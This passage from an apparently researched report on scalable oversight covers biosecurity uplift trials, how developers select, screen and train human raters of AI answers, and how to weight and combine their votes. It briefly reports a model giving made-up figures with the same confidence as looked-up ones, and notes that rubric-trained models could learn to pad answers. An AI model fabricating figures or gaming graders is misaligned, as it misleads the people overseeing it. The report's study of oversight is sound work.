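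Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, 41% to 31%, but scored lower on one about molecular biology, 25% to 33%. They outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

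The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison doesn't show that novices with AI judge better than experts. Nor does it show that the novices judged the AI's answers well, since the models often scored higher alone. On the molecular biology test, AI alone reached 49%, nearly twice what novices achieved with its help. Most of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

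Novices with AI were also overconfident, scoring only about 45% on answers they were completely sure of. A developer who used them as raters would get more right answers than from unaided novices but couldn't rely on them to flag the wrong ones.

These large gains do not necessarily contradict the Active Site result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift in written tests with uplift in laboratory work. A test presents a well-posed question that someone who knew the subject had to write. In a laboratory, a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong.

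### Spotting a plan that would fail

Hong and colleagues saw this in the DNA assembly part of the trial. The models often recommended the wrong pieces or materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or to ask a good follow-up question, whereas an expert can reject bad advice and use the rest.

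Even a doctorate in biology may not give a rater enough expertise. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a trial from spring 2026 in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. None of them specialised in biological weapons or biodefence. Graders marked the plans with a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

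The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview knew the general subject and had expert-level help and plenty of time, but they still missed an average of 4.3 critical failures in their plans. Ten who used an earlier model missed an average of 6.6, and none of the plans was complete.

Much of the expert knowledge in this method is in the list of critical failures. A plan might earn 90 points out of 96 and still be useless, so an overall impression, or even the total score, could hide a critical failure. Only someone who understands the procedure can say which omissions would make a plan useless rather than just untidy. Once an expert has listed them, a careful generalist might be able to check some items, such as whether the plan states a quantity at all. Anthropic didn't compare expert and non-expert graders, so we don't know how far this would work.

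Rubrics can underrate good answers that don't take the form the rubric writers expected. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had scored slightly lower than earlier models on one long virology task. Its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't become less capable. A grader who only checked answers against the rubric would have missed that, and a model trained on her scores would have learned to write longer answers.

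Red-teamers found other easily overlooked mistakes in the same model's work. It gave figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up, and the only way to tell was to recalculate them. Some errors were simple arithmetic, which a patient generalist could catch if she knew which formula applied. The model also tended to propose elaborate designs where simpler ones were more likely to work. A generalist would have more trouble catching this, because an elaborate design may contain no false statements.

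Experts have the same trouble outside their own specialities. Several testers of Mythos Preview had the impression that it helped most in fields the user knew little about. One of them pointed out that this impression may arise because people find it harder to recognise errors in fields they don't know. An immunologist grading a plan that also covers chemistry and engineering is a domain expert for only part of it, and may be most impressed by the parts she can't check.

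### How developers choose experts, and how far they agree

To test Mythos Preview for biological risk, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons tested the model on chemistry. Anthropic describes these people by their fields and experience, and doesn't report any test of how accurately they judge.

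Each expert worked with the model on an attack scenario and then rated how much the model had helped, on this scale:

- **0:** nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search
- **1:** comparable to a junior specialist
- **2:** saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields
- **3:** comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist
- **4:** rare insights, comparable to those of a world-leading expert

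The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2. Only two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and the biologists' median was again 2. Of three chemistry experts, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0.

That disagreement is hard to interpret because the experts didn't all rate the same output. Each had developed a scenario in their own conversation with the model. The one who gave a 0 may have had stricter standards, a harder problem or less skill at prompting. To measure agreement, Anthropic would need several experts to rate the same transcripts independently, as Kim and colleagues did with criticisms of scientific papers.

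Red-teamers who grade their own sessions also have trouble finding flaws in plans they have spent hours improving, and their ratings mix the model's contribution with their own. Experts who tested Mythos 5 rated the scenarios they had produced with it as largely feasible. They may have been right, because they could supply what the model lacked. Separate graders found technical gaps in even the best plans that biologists without weapons expertise had made with Mythos Preview.

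*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier expert red-teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on qualitative judgments, with no control group and no threshold set in advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report does give thresholds. A median rating of 2 or more would be a sign that a model could help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a sign that it could help with novel and more destructive weapons.

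The second rule depends heavily on panel size. Suppose a fifth of qualified experts would give a model a 4. The chance that a panel includes none of them is about 7% with 12 members and about 50% with three. All members of a three-person panel would have to give a 4 to trigger the warning, so one sceptic could prevent it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 report, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably didn't cross the higher threshold, but objects that the conclusion relies too much on subjective ratings from what may be fewer than ten people.

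### When the model outscores its graders

By early 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even on questions in their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 58% on the VCT. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio found that OpenAI's mid-2026 model outscored every human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge.

This weakens the case for treating an expert's own answer as ground truth. Suppose a model gets 58% of questions right and an expert gets 22%, and that their successes are independent. When only one of them is right, it will be the model 83% of the time:

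(0.58 × 0.78) / (0.58 × 0.78 + 0.42 × 0.22) ≈ 0.83

If they tend to find the same questions hard, the model's share is even higher. So an expert who marks an answer wrong only because she would have answered differently will often be mistaken. Her objection is much more useful if she gives a reason that others can check, such as a calculation or a published result.

Written tests also leave out much of what graders do. SecureBio's biologists had long technical conversations with the model and concluded that it still needed human input because its judgment and perspective were limited. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it made overoptimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert who can't outscore the model on a written test may therefore still know which of its assumptions to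 challenge.

Anthropic also tested how much specialist knowledge adds by pairing biologists with people skilled at using AI. Each team had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease, and independent experts graded the results. Of the teams using Mythos 5, three had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist with a doctorate. Two of the microbiologists' teams beat all three specialist teams. If speciality made no difference, microbiologists' teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

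In the September exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored marginally higher than three teams with general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The specialists did notice that combining certain resistance genes had a drawback the model hadn't mentioned. Anthropic concludes that AI largely closed the gap in expertise. But nobody tested the plans by growing the crops, and the specialists' plans may have been better in ways the graders couldn't see on paper.

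Trials with physical outcomes could settle such doubts. Researchers could collect participants' written plans before the laboratory work starts, ask virologists, general biologists and good reasoners from other fields to predict which plans will succeed, and compare the predictions with the measured results. Graders would then have a record of accuracy, as forecasters do. Active Site's core tasks would have suited this poorly because only nine people completed them, but the cell-growing task would have worked because it had many successes and many failures.

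However, such trials are slow. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the Active Site study says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. Between trials, developers would still have to base release decisions on experts' reading of plans that nobody has tried.

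## How should raters be screened and trained?

Anthropic isn't unusual in reporting no test of how accurately its biology experts judge. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7%.

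Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted how often papers reported screening crowd workers. The share of all tasks with reported screening fell from 24.3% in 2018–2021 to 17.9% in 2022–2025 because researchers hired crowd workers less often. Among crowdsourced tasks, the share rose from about 52% to 72%. Some researchers may also have screened people without mentioning it. But a typical screen required only a 95% approval rate in earlier jobs, and Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers barely read the stories despite passing a similar screen. Kunilovskaya and colleagues didn't count how often researchers screened experts.

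A more careful developer could check raters in five stages, starting with the cheapest. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Stage | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential check | Training and experience in the field | Minutes per applicant | Qualified people may still judge AI answers badly |
| Trait test | Reasoning ability or attention | 3 to 60 minutes per applicant | The trait may matter little for the task, and applicants can look up well-known puzzles |
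| Sample of the real task | Accuracy on work like the job | One or more paid hours per applicant, plus experts' time to write the answer key | Short samples depend on luck, and people try harder than they will later |
| Hidden gold items | Accuracy during ordinary work | Perhaps 5% to 10% of raters' paid time | Raters learn to recognise the items, or the key is wrong |
| Periodic re-test | Whether accuracy has changed | About an hour every few months, with new items each time | A rater whose first score was lucky seems to get worse |

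### How much can selection gain?

A standard formula from personnel psychology estimates how much better the people a developer hires will be than the average applicant:

expected gain = validity × selection intensity × spread of true skill

Validity is the correlation between applicants' test scores and their true skill. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the average score of those hired is above the average of all applicants. It is 0.80 if the developer hires the top half, 1.40 for the top 20% and 2.06 for the top 5%. The spread is the standard deviation of applicants' true accuracy.

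Suppose the spread is 6 percentage points, which is close to the differences between judges in Michael and colleagues' debates. Hiring the top 20% on a test with a validity of 0.3 would then raise accuracy by 0.3 × 1.40 × 6, or about 2.5 points. A validity of 0.6 would double that to 5 points. Even a good test helps little if applicants hardly differ. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues seemed to have similar true accuracy, and with a spread of 2 points the first test would raise accuracy by only 0.8 points.

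Psychologists have measured the validity of hiring tests for decades, mostly by comparing scores with supervisors' ratings of job performance. For many years the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues revised them downwards in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

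| Test | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Gain at the 2022 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 3.4 points |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 2.8 points |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.6 points |

The gains assume that a developer hires the top 20% and that the spread is 6 points. The revision was mainly due to a dispute over correcting for restriction of range. Earlier researchers had raised their correlations because employers had already turned away low scorers. Sackett and colleagues argued that such a large correction was unjustified, since most of the studies had tested existing employees who had not been selected with the test in question. A later analysis of studies from this century put the validity of mental ability tests at only 0.22. Other psychologists dispute how far the old figures should fall.

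None of these jobs was judging an AI's work. Still, the figures are a useful check on the correlations of 0.6 and above that Merkle and colleagues found between cognitive tests and forecasting. They also don't support the idea that a general reasoning test would pick better workers than a test of job knowledge.

### Credentials, quick tests and samples of the work

Credentials are a poor way to rank people who all have them. In the 1998 review, years of education had a validity of only 0.10, so selecting by it would gain 0.8 points. But hospitals don't hire surgeons without medical training, so hiring studies can't show how much worse an untrained surgeon would be. A chemistry degree may be a sensible minimum for judging chemistry questions like those in GPQA, which outsiders could hardly answer even with a search engine.

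Trait tests are attractive because they are quick. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) tried one that took two minutes. Participants turned a mouse wheel to follow the changing brightness of a green screen for one minute and the changing pitch of a tone for another. They then watched 30 one-minute clips of shooting games and used the wheel to show how engaged the player seemed. The test correctly predicted whether a participant would be reliable at this second task for 16 of the 20 people (80%).

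That figure overstates how useful the test was. Ten of the participants were trained researchers and students at the University of Malta, and the other ten were Mechanical Turk workers, who all failed the test and were unreliable afterwards. Predicting, without the test, that the trained people would be reliable and the crowd workers wouldn't would have been right for 19 of the 20. Among the trained people, the test correctly predicted reliability for only six of ten, and it would have rejected three who turned out to be reliable.

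"Reliable" here also meant agreeing with the rest of one's own group, since there is no correct answer to how engaged a player seems. The crowd workers used their own equipment, while the trained people sat in the same room with the same screen and headphones. A developer should therefore check a screening test within the group she intends to hire from, because a test that separates professionals from crowd workers may be useless for choosing among professionals.

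A sample of the real task avoids much of this problem because it closely resembles the job. Its main weakness is that scores depend partly on luck. If raters' true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the validity of a 20-item sample is at most 6 / √(6² + 8.9²), or about 0.56, where 8.9 points is the standard error of a score. With 100 items it could reach 0.83. The work samples in hiring research did worse than that, probably because a short exercise leaves out much of an ordinary job and supervisors' ratings are unreliable.

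Suppose a developer needs ten raters. She could test 50 applicants on 100 items each, which takes 5,000 judgments, or 200 applicants on 20 items each, which takes 4,000. Either would gain about 7 points by the formula. Generalists are easy to find, so she can make up for a short test by testing more of them. Fewer than 200 virologists may be willing to apply, so specialists need a longer test.

### Where gold items come from

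To build a work sample or a set of gold items, a developer needs AI answers whose mistakes are known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long answers in which experts confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. It has 222 usable items in medicine, 382 based on GPQA Diamond, 190 on applying theorems and 1,266 on computer programs. Three smaller sets have labels for every sentence, with 212 answers about surgery, 120 about Lojban and 40 about American law.

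Developers can use the error notes to test whether a rater can name the mistake as well as notice that something is wrong. A rater who rejects half of all answers at random will catch half of the wrong ones but will rarely explain what is wrong with them. The table shows how often people with relevant expertise and the best of the AI models tested (all from 2025 or earlier) named the marked error.

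| Material | Human experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Program arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | 26% | 40% |
| Law | 59% | 82% |
| Surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The human figures are rough. The medical exam figure comes from a single clinician, and the surgery figure is a majority vote of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. An AI model decided whether each explanation matched the key, and style may have affected its decisions. Experts agreed so little about the faulty arguments with right conclusions that a developer who used them for screening would risk rejecting good raters over unclear items.

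Many of the errors are also artificial, inserted deliberately by people or models. A rater who is good at spotting planted errors may still miss the mistakes of a model that has learned to persuade. A developer should therefore add real mistakes later found in her own model's output, and keep replacing old items as the model changes. She also needs to keep her items private. The *FindTheFlaws* answers are online, where raters can look them up and AI models can learn them, so the method is more useful for hiring than the items.

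Hidden gold items show how raters behave when they don't know they're being tested, but the results accumulate slowly. If 5% of a rater's 400 monthly judgments are gold items, she sees 20 a month. At that rate, a developer would need about seven months to reliably detect a drop in her accuracy from 80% to 70%. It makes sense to use more gold items with new raters and after each model change, when accuracy is most likely to differ from the last test.

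Gold items, which are test questions with known answers, can't cover questions that nobody knows how to check. A rater's high score on gold items is evidence of how well they will judge those questions only if judging skill carries over. Irving and Askell conjectured that it does.

### Raters who secretly use AI

A rater can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its verdict as her own. The developer then pays for human oversight but gets another AI's opinion, which may contain the same mistakes as the answer under review. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers in an experiment used a language model to summarise texts. Asking workers not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut that share by about half. Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot for summarising than for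 judging, but chatbots have since become far better and more common.

Strict screening can increase the share of raters who secretly use AI. Suppose 30% of applicants secretly use AI and average 93% on the test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the rest average 75%, with a standard deviation of 8. If the developer hires the top 20%, more than nine in ten hires will be secret AI users. The test would accurately measure how well applicants answered its questions but would still select the wrong people.

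Supervised tests keep applicants from using chatbots during hiring, but not afterwards. A developer can include gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and look for raters who repeatedly make the same mistakes as the chatbots, in the same words. Matching verdicts alone don't prove that a rater used a chatbot, since a tempting wrong answer may fool people too.

She could instead let raters use AI openly and test them with it. Each rater's score would be the number of errors they catch that the AI misses, minus some penalty for correct answers they reject. A rater who only copies the AI would score zero, however accurate the AI was.

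### Checking raters after hiring them

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that kept testing people long after it hired them. An AI drafts a detailed description of a short video, and a person writes a critique that the AI uses to correct it. The work takes a trained eye. Crowd workers confused a high camera angle with a bird's-eye view, and described an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its outline.

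More than 600 people applied, most of them with experience in fields such as film-making or game design. They took multiple-choice exams on camera movement and composition that used more than 150 videos in all. Anyone who couldn't reach 90% on a section in three attempts had to leave. About 30 people scored above 90% overall and began by labelling simple features of videos. After labelling more than 300 videos and building a strong record, about 20 moved up to writing critiques, and about eight of those became reviewers who checked everyone else's work.

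The project chooses its reviewers, who are its most trusted people, by their record at the job. To become a reviewer, a person has to complete at least one set of ten videos a day and reach 80% to 90% accuracy on three sets in a row. Three sets contain 150 descriptions, so luck affects the result much less than in a 20-item test.

Pay depends on accuracy too. A critique writer earns $30 for a set, plus $5 if every task is at least 90% accurate, and loses up to $15 if accuracy is very low. A video takes about 15 minutes, so the basic rate is roughly $12 an hour. A reviewer earns $15 for a set that is almost free of errors and up to $35 for one with many errors.

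Paying reviewers for the errors they find discourages them from approving everything, but it also gives them a reason to invent errors. Cen and colleagues limit this by letting writers appeal and by checking reviewers' work at random. Reviewers who make serious mistakes must redo the set, and the project suspends them after three such incidents.

The second check seems to have been worth the effort. A model trained on the critiques before review picked the corrected description over the AI's draft 73% of the time, while one trained on the reviewed critiques did so 90% of the time. Some of that gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' habits, since the descriptions in the test had been through the same review.

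### Can training replace selection?

Training was the project's largest cost. New annotators usually needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. Cen and colleagues also trained a few people without a professional background, who took more than three months to reach the same level. This shows that training can supply this kind of expertise, but the trainees were unusually motivated, and some were the researchers themselves. Teaching someone enough virology to judge a laboratory plan would probably take much longer.

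Practice without feedback had much less effect in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five people read AI-written dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager, and identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other fifteen were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. They had a lesson on the techniques before starting, but nobody told them which of their labels were right.

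The raters became faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, and they rated themselves as more competent. But agreement among the experts rose only from 0.383 to 0.405 on Krippendorff's alpha, while agreement among the non-experts went from 0.290 to 0.286. After labelling about 200 dialogues, the non-experts still agreed with each other less than the experts had at the start.

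The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show whether anyone became more accurate. AI models did slightly better when they learned from the later labels. The best score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, where 1 means choosing exactly the techniques that a majority of the raters chose. The experiment also had no comparison group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice without the practice in between. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on raters' own reports of whether they have improved, because confidence rose in both groups and would have led a developer to think that practice had worked equally well for everyone.

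Feedback probably made the difference in the video project, where trainees compared their critiques with expert versions and could ask why an answer was wrong. It is reasonable to select people for what takes years to learn, such as a scientific field, and to train them in what takes weeks, such as the rating rules and the mistakes a particular model tends to make. Careful reading is harder to assign to either group, because training can teach a rater what to look for, but she may go back to skimming once it ends. Hidden gold items are therefore needed to check that she still reads carefully.

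### Does screening remove dissent?

A screening test favors people who think like the developers if the developers write the answer key. OpenAI used such a test when it hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' labels matched the researchers' own. The cutoff was around 75%. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers had agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a candidate could have failed despite agreeing with the researchers as often as they agreed with each other.

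Suppose 30% of the items in such a test are political jokes. One candidate agrees with the researchers on 95% of the other items but only 25% of the jokes, because she has different views about what is offensive. She scores 74% and fails. A careless candidate who agrees on 76% of all items passes, so the developer excludes a rater with a consistent point of view and keeps one who adds noise to the ratings.

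OpenAI's results are some evidence that screening did not simply select like-minded raters. The company hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened group did. If screening had kept only like-minded people, the screened group would probably have agreed with each other more often, but they agreed slightly less often, 72.6% of the time against 77.3% for the unscreened group. However, most of the requests were everyday ones that few people would have strong views about, and a minority could disagree about a few sensitive subjects without changing the averages much.

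For factual questions, the best remedy is an independent answer key. Appeals help when the key is wrong. The annotators in the video project could challenge an official answer during training, and a developer who reads such challenges may find that a candidate failed for giving a correct answer. Reviewing appeals takes staff time, and the people who decide them may also have written the key.

Developers can also show raters the same item again later and check whether their answers match. Markiewicz and colleagues cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues that recommends this for subjective tasks, because a rater with an unusual but genuine view should answer consistently, while a careless rater often won't. The candidate who disagreed about political jokes would pass, but so would someone who is consistently mistaken, so the test works better for matters of opinion than for matters of fact.

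When labels are meant to record opinions, agreement with the developers shouldn't be a condition of hiring. If mostly white researchers wrote the answer key for a test on offensive comments, the test could reject Black candidates disproportionately because of the difference in ratings that Pei and Jurgens found. The developers would then be measuring offensiveness without the people most likely to notice it. They could instead screen candidates for attention and choose the mix of backgrounds separately.

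Many questions in scalable oversight, such as whether a research plan is promising, aren't matters of opinion but have no answer key independent of the developers. Some bias towards the developers' views is therefore hard to avoid in a screening test, but they can measure it by hiring a small random sample of the applicants who failed and giving them the same work as the other raters. If these applicants miss more of the errors that are later discovered, the test is working. If they are just as accurate but object to different things, the test has been screening out dissenters who might have caught errors the other raters missed.

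## How should raters' judgments be weighted and combined?

Even carefully selected raters will sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same answer, so a developer needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest rule is to count votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed when this works well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers majority votes between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If every voter is right more than half the time, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, larger groups are more accurate and a large enough group is almost always right.

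For example, a majority vote of five raters who are each right 70% of the time will be right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of nine will be right 90% of the time. But the theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If a question is so misleading that each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of 25 only 15%.

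By this arithmetic, nine independent generalists with 70% accuracy are as good as one expert with 90%, and cheaper if she charges more than nine times what each of them does. If the generalists were right only 60% of the time, matching her would take about 40 of them. *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem that balance voters' salaries against the cost of wrong decisions.

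### One expert and four generalists

A developer who has both kinds of rater can give their votes different weights. Suppose an AI's answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and a rater with accuracy p accepts it. She would do that with probability p if the answer were correct and 1 − p if it were wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds that it is correct by p / (1 − p). Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives each rater a weight:

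weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights on each side and accepts the verdict with the larger total. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) shows that no other rule is more accurate when voters are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand.

Suppose one expert who is right 90% of the time and four generalists who are each right 70% of the time judge every answer. The expert gets a weight of 2.20, and each generalist gets 0.85.

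| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The expert decides alone | 90.0% |
| Simple majority of the five | 89.0% |
| Vote with log-odds weights | 91.7% |

A simple majority vote is less accurate than the expert alone because three generalists can outvote her. With the weights, she is outvoted only when all four generalists disagree with her (4 × 0.85 ≈ 3.39, more than her 2.20), and in those cases they are right 77% of the time.

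The weights don't have to be exact. In this example, any estimate of the expert's accuracy between 85% and 97% leads to the same rule. Below that range, simple majority is best, and above it the expert should decide alone.

Shapley and Grofman point out that a person's weight depends only on her own accuracy, although her influence also depends on who else is voting. If three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the group should always follow the third. If the first improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, even though the third person's weight hasn't changed.

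Acceptances and rejections may deserve different weights too. The experts in *EduPanel* rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 4.4, which gives it a weight of 1.48, while an acceptance has a weight of 0.47. One rejection should slightly outweigh three acceptances. The developer should also include the model's prior log-odds of being right. If the model is right 77% of the time, this adds 1.21 in favor of acceptance.

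In practice, the developer has to estimate raters' accuracy from a test. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses this case and finds that, without prior assumptions about the voters, there is no single best rule for using the estimates. Putting test scores straight into the formula can fail badly, because a rater who gets 20 out of 20 would receive infinite weight and overrule everyone else.

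A safer method is to move each score towards the average, and to move it further when the test is short. If raters' true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best estimate of a rater's true accuracy after a perfect score on a 20-item test is about 86%. That rater's weight would then be 1.8, compared with 1.4 for an average rater.

### When raters make the same mistakes

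Generalists often read the same websites and find the same wrong answers tempting. To see how much this matters, suppose the four generalists all vote the same way on some share of the answers, and each is still right 70% of the time overall. The correlation between any two generalists' mistakes then equals that share.

| Share of answers on which generalists vote together | Simple majority | Log-odds weights | Expert alone |
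|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 85.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The weighted vote loses its advantage over the expert once the correlation exceeds about 0.08. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members make related mistakes, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as one voter. If the four generalists always voted together, they would count as one rater with 70% accuracy, and the expert's vote should always decide the outcome.

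Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The measure was the effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 2.6.

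Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 on the same questions, and 4.0 and 4.8 on two other sets. People seem to share fewer errors than AI models, but these figures are biased in people's favor. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct.

Accurate judges can still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. The textbooks and training that make human experts accurate may also give them the same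 blind spots.

Adding different kinds of judges can make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the best three models alone reached 93.3%. On a harder set of comparisons, the mixed panel was the most accurate at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three models. Mixing experts with generalists might also be most useful on questions that experts often get wrong, though human raters may not behave like these models.

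Shared errors also make small differences look more certain than they are. In samples of 100 comparisons with ten AI judges each, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and 52% of the time when they counted each comparison once.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If there are no gold items, a developer can still estimate how accurate raters are from the pattern of their agreements. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 AI answers. They are unanimous on 45. Ben disagrees with the other two on 21, Carla on 21 and Ana on 13. In a simplified version, where each rater has one accuracy and answers are equally likely to be correct or wrong, the algorithm works as follows:

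1. Treat the majority verdict as the truth. By this standard, Ana is right 87% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 79% of the time.
2. Use these accuracies to weight the votes, and calculate how likely each verdict is to be right. When Ana is outvoted, her verdict has a 32% chance.
3. Estimate the raters' accuracies again, using these probabilities. Each answer on which Ana was outvoted now counts as 0.32 of a right verdict for her. Her accuracy becomes 85%, and the others' becomes 74%.
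4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, which takes about 100 rounds here.

The table shows how the probability that Ana's verdict is right changes.

| Who disagrees | Answers | Step 1 | First time through step 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Ben | 21 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Carla | 21 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Ana | 13 | 0% | 32% | 62% |

The algorithm's final accuracy estimates are 90% for Ana and 70% each for Ben and Carla, and it reverses the majority verdict on the 13 answers where Ben and Carla outvoted Ana. It can do this because Ben and Carla each agree with Ana on 66 answers but with each other on only 58. If the three raters' mistakes are independent, the most likely explanation is that Ana is usually right and that Ben and Carla make different errors.

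The full method also estimates the share of correct answers and gives each rater separate error rates for correct and wrong answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when at least three raters of varying reliability agree only modestly.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that all answers are equally hard to judge. In 2009, Jacob Whitehill and colleagues accounted for difficulty with a formula in which a rater's chance of being right is 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is her ability and b is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60% on one with an easiness of 0.2. Missing a hard item therefore doesn't lower a rater's estimated ability much. But the formula assumes that competent raters never do worse than guessing, even on the hardest items, and a persuasive wrong answer can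 make most raters do worse than that.

Both models fail when most raters share a misconception. Suppose three of five raters believe a popular myth about nutrition. They will agree with each other on every answer that mentions it, so the algorithm will rate them as accurate and the two who know better as inaccurate. It will then give those two less weight on other subjects too, whereas a simple majority vote would still count all five equally.

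In Kohli's results, the algorithm recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, but the actual panel of nine models was right 72% of the time. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the right answers. No set of weights could have corrected the panel's answers on the 51 of 1,000 items that all nine models got wrong.

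A small set of gold items can help reveal when the majority is wrong about a subject. Hossain and colleagues suggest using such a set to choose the voting rule as well as to estimate accuracy. When they tried this on eight sets of factual questions, the method selected simple majority every time.

### Other ways to choose whose vote counts

Raters can also weight their own votes by saying how confident they are. This should work if they are well calibrated, but *Can simple transmission chains foster collective intelligence in binary-choice tasks?* (2017) notes that confidence is not a consistent guide to accuracy. Confidence is least useful on counterintuitive questions like those Jones and colleagues asked, where people were often confidently wrong.

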